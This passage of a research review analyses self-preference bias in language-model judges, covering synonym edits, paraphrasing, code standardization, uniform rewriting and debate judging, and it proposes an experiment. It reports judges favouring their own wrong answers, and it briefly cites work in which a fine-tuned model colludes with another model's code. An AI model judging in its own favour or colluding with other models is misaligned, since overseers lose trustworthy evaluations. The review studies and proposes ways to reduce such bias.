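A separate prompt asked each judge which of the two answers it had written. On the harmful cases, recognition and preference correlated at 0.63 over about 6,700 verdicts, so judges tended to prefer the wrong answers that they also claimed as their own. This fits the recognition view, but it would also happen if judges answered both questions by picking the answer they agreed with. Davidson and colleagues' models seemed to do something similar, picking the best answer when asked for their own.

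A correlation can't separate these possibilities, so Mahbub and Feng replaced two words of the judge's own reason with synonyms. Recognition fell, especially for the stronger judges, and accuracy on the harmful cases rose. They then repeated the test with four more judges:

| Judge | Accuracy on harmful cases, before | After | Recognition, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.78% | 33.52% | 8.28% | 7.11% |
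| Kimi-K2 | 28.84% | 32.18% | 66.99% | 65.89% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.28% | 31.43% | 76.23% | 72.94% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.56% | 63.94% | 46.17% | 42.84% |

All four judges improved, but most of the harmful choices remained. Kimi-K2 picked its own wrong answer 71% of the time before the edit and 68% after.

The gains in accuracy also don't follow the changes in recognition. Mistral-Small's accuracy rose the most, by 6.7 points, although it almost never recognized its own answers even before the edit. Its recognition fell by only 1.2 points, while GPT-OSS lost 3.3 points of recognition and gained about half as much accuracy. The comparison is rough, because the recognition scores cover more than the harmful cases. But if the edit worked by hiding the author, it should have done least for a judge that hardly ever recognized its own answers.

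Part of the gain could come from how the researchers handled inconsistent verdicts. Suppose a judge is consistent on 100 harmful pairs and right on 30 of them. An edit then makes it inconsistent on 10 of the pairs it had got wrong. If the researchers discard those pairs, accuracy rises from 30% to 33%. The judge's preference for its own answer would be weaker, but it would still choose the correct answer on only 30 pairs.

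### Did the edit just make the answer worse?

A clumsy synonym could make the judge's own answer less convincing, which would also lower the judge's preference for it. Mahbub and Feng tested this by having each judge evaluate edited versions of both its own answers and other models' answers. All the judges changed their preferences much more when the edited answer was their own. If the edits had only damaged the answers, judges should have reacted about equally to edits of anyone's text.

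They also hired 30 people to compare the original and edited versions of 500 answers. Five people judged each answer, for a total of 2,500 comparisons. The raters had no detectable preference for either version. A study of this size would reveal a strong preference for the original wording but could miss one of a few percentage points, so the comparison with other models' answers is the more important control.

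That control rules out general damage better than it rules out a preference for familiar text. Replacing two words has little effect on the perplexity of a long answer, but these reasons were short. Suppose the judge's own reason has 25 words, and the synonyms reduce the probability of two of them from 1/4 to 1/64. Its perplexity rises by a factor of 16^(2/25), or about 25%. In another model's reason, the original words would have been less probable, say 1/16, and the same edit would raise perplexity by only about 12%. A judge that rewards predictable text would then react more to edits of its own answers, even if it could not tell who wrote them.

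Mahbub and Feng also applied the edit when the judge's own answer was right, to see how it affected accuracy over all the pairs. Accuracy rose for six of the nine judges, by up to 5.35 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B. It fell by 0.26 for Mistral-Small, 1.06 for Llama-4-Maverick and 2.80 for DeepSeek-V3.

The loss for DeepSeek-V3 is what we might expect if the edit makes a judge less likely to pick its own answer, whether or not that answer is right. If the edit lowers that rate by three percentage points in both cases, a judge whose own answer is wrong in two thirds of the pairs gains one point of accuracy overall, and a judge whose own answer is right in two thirds loses one. DeepSeek-V3's answer was right 66% of the time, according to the answer key. The edit can therefore reduce a strong judge's harmful self-preference and still make its verdicts less accurate overall.

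### When the judge restates its rival's answer

Mahbub and Feng found that paraphrasing by the judge made judges better at identifying their own answers and more likely to choose their own wrong answers. They tested it because they expected a thorough change of style to help more than two synonyms.

Recognition could rise because paraphrasing removes differences in style that might have misled the judge. In the ferry case, model A's answer is that the captain was at fault, and B's answer, which A has paraphrased, is that the crew left a cargo door open. Both answers are now in A's style, but only one reaches A's conclusion, so the conclusion is the obvious clue when A has to identify its own answer.

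Mahbub and Feng give the same explanation for the stronger preference. They argue that once style no longer distinguishes the answers, the judge picks the one that matches its own beliefs. They conclude that no method can completely eliminate self-preference, because the judge would have to decide independently of its beliefs about what is correct.

This explains why a preference remains after the paraphrase, but not why it grows. In the earlier model of judging, with bonuses *w* for familiar wording and *s* for shared belief, let *q* be the amount by which the rival's answer is better. The judge's log-odds of picking its own answer are

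*w* + *s* − *q*.

If the paraphrase removes only the advantage in wording, the log-odds become *s* − *q*, and the preference should fall as long as *w* is positive.

One possible reason for the increase is that the paraphrase made the rival's answer worse. If it cost that answer an amount *d* in quality, the log-odds after the paraphrase are

*s* − *q* + *d*,

which is higher than before whenever *d* is greater than *w*. The judge was restating a correct answer that it had itself got wrong, so it could easily have dropped or softened the decisive evidence. For example, B might have cited the engineer's log to show that the cargo door was open, and A might have reduced this to "the door may have been open". The instruction was to preserve the meaning, but the comparison with other models' answers and the human ratings concern the synonym edit, so they don't tell us whether the paraphrases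 did so.

Alternatively, *w* may have been negative for some judges. Mahbub and Feng found that the weaker models often preferred other models' reasoning even when their own answer was correct. If the rival wrote better, rewriting its answer in the judge's weaker prose would remove that advantage. The judge may also give more weight to belief when the styles match, in which case *s* itself would grow. This last possibility is closest to Mahbub and Feng's explanation, and a fixed bonus for each cause can't represent it.

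### Arguments for the other model's answer

To test whether style or belief mattered more, Mahbub and Feng had each model write a reason for the option its rival had chosen. In the ferry case, A would argue that the cargo door was to blame, and B would argue that it was the captain. Judge A would then see its original conclusion in B's words and B's conclusion in its own words.

The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the rival's correct option when they had written the argument for it. The two weaker judges became less accurate because the rival's argument for their original wrong option made them more likely to keep it. Mahbub and Feng interpret the first result as a preference for familiar style that can override the judge's original choice, though the judges usually kept that choice.

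Differences in the quality of the arguments could produce the same pattern. A strong model probably writes a better case for either option than a weak one. When the models exchange sides, the strong judge sees the correct answer with a better argument and its original answer with a worse one. The weak judge sees the reverse. If both chose the answer with the better argument, the strong judge would seem to favor its own style and the weak judge would seem to favor its rival's. Verdicts from a judge that had written neither argument would help separate quality from self-preference.

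### Restyled code

Mahbub and Feng also tested a change of style on short programs, where they could check that the content stayed the same. The judges were Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, and in each pair the judge's own solution was again wrong and its rival's was right. Qwen3-Coder-480B rewrote the judge's solution in a different programming style but left the comments alone. The researchers ran both versions on the test cases and discarded the 2% of solutions whose output had changed.

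Accuracy rose in eight of the twelve pairings of judge and rival, and stayed the same in the other four. Most of the large gains came from Llama-3.3-70B:

| Rival of Llama-3.3-70B | Accuracy before | After | Recognition before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14.3% | 35.7% | 35.7% | 30.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7% | 54.6% | 13.6% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 50.0% | 6.9% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.7% | 83.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
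| Mistral 7B | 37.5% | 50.0% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 13.3% | 13.3% | 33.3% | 20.0% |

These percentages seem to come from very few programs. The rise from 14.3% to 35.7% matches an increase from two to five correct verdicts out of 14, and 66.7% and 83.3% match four and five out of six. The number of pairs also seems to have changed between conditions. For Llama-3.1-70B against GPT-3.5, 25.71% and 35.29% fit 9 of 35 and 12 of 34, but no single number of pairs below 100 could produce both.

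The recognition scores are just as noisy, but they don't suggest that accuracy rose because the judge could no longer recognize its own code. Accuracy rose the most against GPT-3.5, where recognition did not fall, and stayed the same against Phi-3.5 Mini, where recognition fell the most. Across both judges, recognition fell in seven pairings, rose in two and did not change in three.

The code test shows that a judge's preference can change even when a program's behavior stays the same. It doesn't show whether the preference changed because the judge lost a cue to authorship or because the unfamiliar style made its own mistakes easier to see.

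### How much preference the edits had to remove

To separate self-preference from ordinary judging errors, Roytburg and colleagues applied their evaluator quality baseline to QuALITY, using three of the five original judges. In this table, the middle column is the first figure minus the last:

| Judge | Votes for its own wrong answer | Votes for other models' wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
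| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 35.3% | 28.8% | +6.5 |

Each row is based on more than 2,000 wrong answers, far more than in most of the paper's tests on mathematics or code. The two small judges have no excess preference for their own answers, and Llama-4-Scout has a clear but modest one. This agrees with Mahbub and Feng's own finding that the three larger models showed harmful self-preference. But the retest included the two strongest judges, Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, only as rivals, so we don't know how much of DeepSeek-V3's preference would remain.

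Llama-4-Scout's excess varied little across its four rivals, from 5.8 to 8.0 points, although it voted for its own wrong answer 25% of the time against Llama-4-Maverick and 53% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B. The raw rate is therefore a poor measure of how strongly this judge favors its own text. For the small judges, the differences were most negative when they faced each other, at −12.9 and −15.2 points. The replacement answers in those comparisons probably came mostly from the larger models, and the judges could have preferred them because they were better written.

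The baseline changes how we should read the synonym results. If a judge that picks its own wrong answer 71% of the time would have picked another model's wrong answer 65% of the time, only six points are self-preference. A gain of three points, which looks trivial next to 71%, might then mean that the edit removed half of the self-preference. We can't do this calculation for Kimi-K2 or the other added judges, because Roytburg and colleagues did not test them.

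The retest also makes it harder to attribute the whole effect of the edit to reduced self-preference. Mahbub and Feng found that even the small judges reacted more to edits of their own answers than to edits of others', although these judges show no excess preference when measured against the baseline. A judge can evidently be sensitive to changes in its own text without overrating it. Results for reworded pairs could show what the edits removed, but Roytburg and colleagues report none.

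### Rewriting both answers through another model

Chen, Wang and colleagues tested uniform rewriting on open-ended requests from AlpacaEval, with DeepSeek-V3 as the rewriter. The researchers report these DBG scores, which measure how much higher a judge rates its own answers than a reference panel does:

| Judge | Rival | Style | DBG score before | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
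| Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 | 30% |

The reductions range from 30% to 61%, although Żatuchin summarizes them as "a third to a half". All four scores moved toward zero, but none reached it. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that style contributes to self-preference and that the content of the answers may account for the rest.

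Only the fall of 11.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B is clearly too large to be due to chance. The fall of 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct amounts to four requests out of 500. If a judge and the panel disagree on a fifth of the requests, the DBG score has a standard error of about two points.

The choice of panel also affects the scores. On their original answers, the two Llama models scored 0.4 and 21.6 with all three panel members, and 3.3 and 18.7 without DeepSeek-V3, which did not serve on the panel for this test. Removing one member therefore moved each score by 2.9 points, more than the 1.9 points by which rewriting lowered the larger model's score.

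Adding the two scores in a pair removes this dependence on the panel. Let *a* and *b* be the win rates that models A and B give their own answers, and let *g* be the rate the panel gives A's. The sum of their DBG scores is

(*a* − *g*) + (*b* − (1 − *g*)) = *a* + *b* − 1.

Adding the two judges' scores cancels out the panel's verdict. The sum is the amount by which the rates at which the judges preferred their own answers exceed 100% in total. For the Llama pair, the sum was 22.0 with either panel, and rewriting lowered it by 61%, to 8.6. For the Qwen pair, it fell by 32%, from 10.4 to 7.1. These sums are better evidence that the judges moved closer to agreement than the four separate scores are.

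Agreement could also have increased because rewriting changed the quality of the answers. The two Llama models were not post-trained to follow instructions, so their answers may have been rough, and DeepSeek-V3 could have improved the weaker model's answers more than the stronger one's. If Llama-3.1-8B chose at random both before and after rewriting, it would give its own answers a win rate of 50% each time. If those answers deserved a win rate of 31.3% before rewriting and 42.8% after it, the model's DBG score would fall from 18.7 to 7.2 with no change in self-preference.

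To check that rewriting had preserved the content, the researchers converted the original and rewritten answers into embeddings and plotted them in two dimensions. The two sets of points largely overlapped. This shows that the rewrites stayed on the same subjects, but a dropped reason or a changed claim could easily go unnoticed in a plot of whole answers. The plotted answers also came from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is not one of the four models in the table.

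Both comparisons are between models of the same family. Related models probably differ less in style than models from different developers, so rewriting might have removed a larger advantage if the models had been unrelated. The researchers did not ask the judges which answer was their own, so the result supports an effect of style but doesn't show whether the judges recognized their answers or just found them familiar.

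### Removing style from code with fixed rules

In both of these experiments, the model doing the rewriting may change the content as well as the style. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) avoids this problem by using a program to put both solutions to a coding problem into a standard form. The program removed comments and type annotations, renamed local variables *v*₀, *v*₁ and so on, and made the formatting uniform. The solutions still passed the same share of tests as before.

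Before this change, some models seemed to recognize their own code. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified its solution 83.9% of the time against DeepSeek-V3, but only 31.5% of the time against GPT-5. Most of the models were choosing the longer and better-documented solution. Across 14 pairings, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the model's own solution was the longer one. Models that wrote long solutions therefore appeared to recognize themselves, while those that wrote short ones did worse than chance.

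Barkhordar and Thapa reran twelve of the authorship tests with the standardized code. Ten results fell to between 44% and 58%, none clearly different from chance. The other two reflected a difference in length that the program had not removed. A trained classifier could still tell most pairs of authors apart, so standardizing the code had removed the cues these models were using but not every sign of authorship.

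They measured self-preference by having both authors judge the same pair of solutions without names. For authors X and Y, the measure is

Δ = *P*(X's solution wins | X judges) − *P*(X's solution wins | Y judges).

This measure equals the sum of two DBG scores, *a* + *b* − 1, so it needs no panel. A third model also judged each pair, so the researchers could tell which of the two authors caused a difference. The only clear self-preference was Claude Haiku's, and it disappeared after standardization.

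This is the best sign so far that treating both texts alike can remove a preference without removing every trace of the author, but it covers only one judge's preference on short Python problems. Claude Haiku also may not have known which code was its own. It may have preferred well-documented code, which it tended to write, even though the prompt told judges to disregard comments and formatting.

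Code is unusually easy to disguise, because changing its comments and local variable names doesn't affect how it runs. Removing the explanations from an argument would remove the argument itself. Training could also make judges use the cues that remain after rewriting. Barkhordar and Thapa cite work by Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in which a model fine-tuned to recognize another model's code could still collude with that model when the comments were missing.

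### Who rewrites, and which texts

The five kinds of edit differ in more than how much they changed:

| Edit | Text changed | Who or what changed it | Effect on the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synonyms (Mahbub and Feng) | The judge's own | Llama-3.3-70B | Fell slightly |
| Judge paraphrasing (Mahbub and Feng) | The rival's | The judge | Rose |
| Restyled code (Mahbub and Feng) | The judge's own | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Fell or stayed the same |
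| Uniform rewriting (Chen, Wang and colleagues) | Both | DeepSeek-V3 | Fell by 30% to 61% |
| Standardized code (Barkhordar and Thapa) | Both | A fixed program | The one clear case disappeared |

The preference rose only when the judge rewrote its rival's answer. In every other test, the change affected either the judge's own text or both texts. This is what we would expect if rewriting tends to cost a text some of its persuasiveness, in addition to whatever it does to authorship cues. Let *d*₁ be the cost to the judge's own answer and *d*₂ the cost to the rival's. If a rewrite removes the difference in wording, the log-odds of the judge picking its own answer become

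*s* − *q* + *d*₂ − *d*₁.

Judge paraphrasing leaves *d*₁ at zero, so any damage to the other answer helps the judge's own. Editing only the judge's answer leaves *d*₂ at zero and has the opposite effect. When one model rewrites both answers, equal damage to each cancels out. This is a better reason to rewrite both than the hope of hiding who wrote them.

The difference is also partly due to the questions. On QuALITY, the two answers always gave different options, so a rewrite had to preserve a disagreement on which the judge had already taken a side. Two answers to an open-ended request can make many of the same points, so more of the preference depends on style. A uniform rewrite of the QuALITY answers might therefore have reduced self-preference less than it did on AlpacaEval, without increasing it. Mahbub and Feng say they did not test editing both answers.

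Rewriting both answers in the same way can still affect them unequally. A rewriter may fill a gap in the reasoning of an answer it agrees with and weaken one it thinks is wrong. The judge is therefore a poor choice of rewriter, since any mistaken belief it holds would affect the text during rewriting and again during judging. A rewriter from the same model family as one author may also leave that author's text nearly unchanged, because the text already has the style it would use, while rewriting the other text heavily.

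Using an unrelated model to rewrite the texts is safer, but that model still has its own biases and habits. It should not be told which text the judge wrote, and it should not later help grade the rewritten texts. A fixed program avoids these biases where it can do the work, as it can for code.

Researchers can check whether rewriting weakens one side's argument more than the other's by adapting Mahbub and Feng's control. Judges unrelated to either model that wrote the arguments would compare the original texts and then the rewritten ones. If they favor one side more often after the rewrite, the rewrite has changed the strength of the case as well as the style. The rewriter should try again, or the judge should see the originals.

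## What changes when the texts are arguments in a debate

No published study seems to have measured a debate judge's self-preference before and after rewriting the arguments. The experiments on rewriting used answers and code. Most debate experiments set copies of one model against each other, so any preference the judge has for that model's writing helps both sides equally. For debates between different models, the effect of rewriting has to be inferred from related experiments.

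### The closest experiments

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, came closest to testing whether judges favor debaters built on their own model. They held a tournament between 20 debaters built on four language models, using questions from QuALITY. The debaters could read and quote the story behind each question, but the judge could not read it. In each match, each debater argued once for each answer, and the researchers averaged the win rates. Repeating the tournament with different models as judges changed the ranking of some debaters, but there was no clear sign that judges ranked debaters built on their own model more highly.

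Rankings are a coarse test of whether a judge favors its own arguments. On the tournament's rating scale, which works like the one in chess, a bonus of 0.4 log-odds is worth about 70 points between equal debaters. The strongest GPT-4-Turbo debater was 62 points above one Claude 2.1 debater and 201 above one based on GPT-3.5. A bonus that size could have reversed the first ranking but not the second. GPT-4-Turbo also chose the most persuasive of several drafts for many of the debaters, which may have made all their arguments more like the ones it prefers. The result is some evidence against a large bonus in models from 2023, but a small one could easily have gone unnoticed.

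In *Re-Search* (2026), models played a two-player questioning game about research papers, and three of the models that asked the questions also served as judges. Each judge rated the questioner from its own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other two judges did. Yet every judge ranked GPT-5.4 first, and the Qwen judge ranked the questioner from its own family last.

### Anonymous agents in multi-agent debate

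"Debate" has another meaning in AI research. In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The majority answer wins, with no separate judge. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested whether these agents treat an answer differently when they know it is their own.

The standard prompt shows an agent its "most recent opinion" followed by the opinions of "other agents". Choi and colleagues removed these labels and listed the opinions in random order. They did not rewrite the text. For cases in which an agent and its peer had disagreed, they measured how often the agent switched to the peer's answer and how often it kept its own. The difference between these two rates is

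Δ = (belief in the peer's answer − belief in its own + *w*ₚ − *w*ₛ) / *T*,

where *w*ₚ and *w*ₛ are the extra weights the agent gives to an answer because it comes from a peer or from itself, and *T* is the total weight over all answers. Without labels, the two extra weights should be equal and cancel. The change in Δ then measures the effect of the labels.

On medical questions with labels, Qwen2.5-32B switched to its peer's answer 80% of the time and kept its own 19% of the time. Without labels, the rates were 51% and 49%, so the difference between them, Δ, fell from 0.608 to 0.024. The model also abandoned correct answers for wrong ones 64% less often, but corrected its own mistakes only 15% less often.

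This is good evidence that labels matter, but in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and test, the labels made agents defer to their peers rather than favor their own answers. The peers in the main experiment were copies of the same model, so the text contained few clues to which answer was the agent's own. When debaters are different models, their style can still identify them after the labels are removed. The experiment therefore supports removing names from a debate transcript, but it can't show whether that is enough.

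### Swapping the sides

In Mahbub and Feng's main tests on QuALITY, each model defended the answer it had chosen. The judge therefore usually agreed with its own text, which makes it hard to tell whether it favored that text for its author or for its conclusion. Debates with assigned sides can separate the two. For example, model A first argues that the captain caused a ferry to sink while model B blames the crew, and then they switch sides. A judge that prefers A's writing will still favor A after the switch, while a judge that believes the captain was at fault will now favor B.

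The following calculation is inferred from the earlier model of judging, and nobody has tested it in a debate. Suppose the arguments are equally strong and the judge belongs to the same model family as A. The judge's prior belief favors answer X by 1.0 in log-odds, and its preference for A's text adds 0.4 to whichever answer A defends. The log-odds that X wins are then 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4 when A argues for it and 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 when B does.

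| | A wins | X wins |
|---|---|---|
| A argues X, B argues Y | 80% | 80% |
| A argues Y, B argues X | 35% | 65% |
| Average of the two | 58% | 72% |
| Average if the judge had no bonus for A | 50% | 73% |

Swapping sides reveals the bias, because A wins 58% of its debates where 50% would be fair. It also nearly cancels the bias's effect on the answers, since X wins 72% of the time, compared with 73% without the bias. But a single verdict still depends on which model defends which answer, because X's chance of winning is 16 percentage points higher when A defends it.

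A large bonus cancels less completely. If the judge favored A by 2.0 instead of 0.4, X would win only 61% of the time on average. A strong belief can also make the judge's bias hard to see in the win rate. If the judge favored X by 3.0 and A by 0.4, A would win 52% of its debates, which looks almost fair. Researchers should therefore compare log-odds as well as win rates. In the original example, half the difference between 1.4 and 0.6 gives the bonus of 0.4, and half their sum gives the belief of 1.0.

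Someone who needs a verdict on one question could hold the debate both ways and accept an answer only if it wins both times. If the two verdicts are independent, the odds of accepting X over Y are

e^1.4 × e^0.6 = e^2,

or about 7 to 1. The bonus has canceled exactly. However, 41% of questions would get no verdict, and the judge's belief now counts twice, so X wins 88% of the accepted verdicts. That makes things worse if X is false.

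Real debaters aren't equally skilled, and a better debater will win more often on both sides. The half-difference then measures A's advantage in skill plus the judge's bonus for A. Adding a second judge, from B's family, can separate skill from bonus. If A's advantage in skill is 0.3 and each judge gives a bonus of 0.4 to the debater from its own family, the half-difference is 0.7 with the judge from A's family and −0.1 with the judge from B's. Subtracting the second from the first removes skill and leaves 0.8, the sum of the two bonuses.

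The two answers may not get equally good arguments either. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their beliefs. If A and B both believe X, X will get the better argument before and after the swap. This makes the judge seem to believe X more strongly than it does, but it doesn't distort the estimated bonus if both debaters gain equally from arguing for X. Debaters may also fail to defend a side they reject. Khan and colleagues found that their debaters often conceded when arguing for the wrong answer, and Carro and colleagues had to tell theirs to argue consistently so they wouldn't drift toward a shared position.

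### What rewriting could add

Rewriting may hide the author better in a debate with assigned sides than it did on QuALITY. On QuALITY, even after the judge paraphrased its rival's answer, the conclusion could still show which answer was the judge's own. When someone else assigns the sides, the conclusion no longer reveals the author, though the choice of evidence still might.

In the example above, a rewrite that completely removed the bonus for A would give X a 73% chance of winning no matter which debater defended it. But the judge would still favor X by 1.0. If Y were correct, the judge would be right only 27% of the time, compared with an average of 28% before the rewrite. On this reasoning, rewriting makes a debate fairer to the debaters and its verdicts more consistent, but does little for average accuracy if the sides are assigned at random.

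Debates are also harder to rewrite than single answers, because debaters respond to each other's words. If B objects that A wrote "ignored" where the log has "received late", and the rewriter has changed A's word to "overlooked", the objection no longer makes sense. The safest approach is probably to let the debaters finish the debate using the original text, then rewrite the whole transcript for the judge and leave all quotations from the source unchanged.

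### Other ways to reduce the bias

The simplest alternative is to use a judge unrelated to either debater. This avoids the risk that a rewriter weakens an argument, and it would remove the bonus for A in the example. But the judge could still believe X, and it may be more closely related to a debater than it looks if one developer trained its model on another's output. The best available judge may also come from a debater's family, so avoiding the bias could mean using a less accurate judge.

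A mixed panel reduces the effect of any one judge's bias. Suppose two arguments are equally good, one judge is related to A and has a bonus of 0.4 for it, and two other judges are neutral. The related judge votes for A 60% of the time, but a majority of the three does so only 55% of the time. Replacing one of the neutral judges with a relative of B that has an equal bonus for B brings this back to 50%. Real bonuses may not be so evenly matched, since Ansari and colleagues found very different amounts of self-preference in their eight judges.

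Asking the same related judge three times and taking the majority verdict would make the bias worse. If each vote goes to A 60% of the time and the votes are independent, A gets a majority 65% of the time. Khan and colleagues found that taking a majority of repeated GPT-4-Turbo verdicts raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, but the debaters in that test were copies of one model, so the judge could not favor one debater's model over the other's.

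The evidence on whether panels are more accurate is mixed. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that panels of judges usually helped, while having judges debate one another often hurt. Carro and colleagues tried group methods with three to seven judges, and none significantly improved the accuracy of model judges. In panels without diverse judges, a correct minority gave up its answer more often than a mistaken minority adopted the correct one, but the pattern reversed in diverse panels. A panel for debates should therefore include several model families, and having the judges vote independently is probably safer than having them discuss the case first.

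Developers can also train judges as a group. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling*, had several judges poll one another and trained each one on the results, without human labels. They report that this reduced the judges' preference for their own responses, and that it improved the judges' performance even when weaker models led the polling. Judges trained on one another's verdicts could still come to make the same mistakes.

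The most direct alternative changes the judge's internal calculations. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, used activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's internal state as it reads. Their judge was Llama-3.1-8B, which compared its own summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's. Three other models decided which summary was better. The researchers made steering vectors in two ways, either by averaging the difference between the judge's internal states in biased and unbiased cases or by optimizing a vector to produce the desired verdict. They then counted how many of the judge's original votes each method reversed:

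| Method | Unjustified votes for its own summary | Justified votes for its own summary | Correct votes for the rival's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about bias in the prompt | 0% | 100% | 88% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred verdicts | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Steering by averages, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Steering by optimization, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |

A perfect method would reverse all the votes in the first column and none in the others. Steering by averages reversed almost all the unjustified votes but also 87% of the justified ones, so the judge picked its rival's summary almost regardless of quality. Suppose a judge casts 30 unjustified votes for itself, 40 justified ones and 30 correct votes for its rival. Steering by averages would correct 29 votes and spoil 42, while fine-tuning would correct 15 and spoil 7. Fine-tuning therefore looks better than it does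 from the headline figure of 97% alone. However, Barzdukas and colleagues write that they trained on "all examples" of the three kinds, so the judge may have already seen its test cases.

Steering also requires access to the judge's internal state, which developers of closed models rarely give to outsiders. The experiment covered only one judge and one kind of text, and included no text written by models related to the judge. For now, swapping sides and choosing judges unrelated to the debaters are safer options for a debate.

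### An experiment to settle the question

A decisive experiment would use several model families as both debaters and judges. Each pair of models would debate every question twice, swapping sides the second time. Every judge would then evaluate each debate in both orders and in two versions, the original and a uniform rewrite. With eight models there are 28 pairs, so each question needs 56 debates and 1,792 verdicts. The questions need an answer key, and each judge should answer them before seeing any arguments.

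In both versions, the researchers would measure the judge's accuracy and how often each debater wins under related and unrelated judges. The difference between those win rates is the bonus. They would also test recognition by asking the judge, in a separate prompt, which side its own model or a relative wrote. If the bonus remains after recognition is gone, it must have another cause. If judges still recognize their relatives but no longer favor them, the rewrite must have removed something else, such as familiar wording. If recognition and the bonus both fall, the judges' perplexity on each text can help separate the explanations.

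Instructions for rewriting debate arguments could start from those in *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026), which rewrote sentences from peer reviews in two stages to hide whether a person or an AI wrote them. The first stage removes cues such as first-person phrasing, abbreviations and emphatic adjectives, and aims for sentences of 12 to 25 words. The second reduces each sentence to its core idea, stated as a fact in 12 to 18 words. Both stages also remove hedges, which would be a mistake in a debate because "The cargo door was probably open" would become "The cargo door was open", a stronger claim than the debater made. The second stage also removes comparisons and evaluations, which arguments often need. A debate experiment could therefore use the first stage but keep the hedges.

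The rewriter should also preserve the ratio between the two sides' lengths, or the researchers should fix both lengths in advance. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo preferred longer arguments, and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tests debate judges for biases including verbosity. If a rewriter shortens one side more than the other, any change in the verdict could be due to length.

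Assigned sides also make it easier to apply the evaluator quality baseline of Roytburg and colleagues, who had to find another model that had made the same kind of mistake as the judge. In a debate, researchers can assign any third model to the side that the judge's relative argued and see whether the judge favors its relative's argument more than the third model's. The comparison should cover both the original and the rewritten debates.

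The number of models matters more than the number of verdicts from each one. Żatuchin calculated the chance of detecting a five-point preference for a model's own text in experiments where every model judges every other model's text:

| Models | Verdicts per author and judge | Total verdicts | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 5,000 | 66% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 25,000 | 81% |
| 5 | 3,000 | 75,000 | 85% |
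| 8 | 200 | 12,800 | 86% |
| 10 | 200 | 20,000 | 92% |

Eight models do about as well as five with only a sixth of the verdicts. The reason is in the standard error of the estimated preference,

√((σ² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) / (*k* − 1)),

where *k* is the number of models, *n* the number of verdicts for each author and judge, *p* the typical rate at which judges choose the text, and σ the variation between particular pairs of author and judge. One judge may happen to like one rival's style, for example. More verdicts reduce only the term with *n*, while more models reduce the whole error. With Żatuchin's values of 0.037 for σ and 0.7 for *p*, five models can never bring the error below about 1.9 points, but ten models with 200 verdicts each bring it to 1.6.

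These figures come from choices between human and model-written descriptions, and Żatuchin warns that they could be off by about ten points. Detecting a change in the preference is also harder than detecting the preference itself, since a rewrite that halved a five-point preference would change it by only 2.5 points. Using the same debates in original and rewritten form helps, because any quirk of a judge that affects both versions equally cancels out. Extra verdicts may be more useful for this comparison than the table suggests. Żatuchin also recommends including several models from each developer, to separate a judge's preference for its own text from its preference for its family's, and recording which text came first in every trial.
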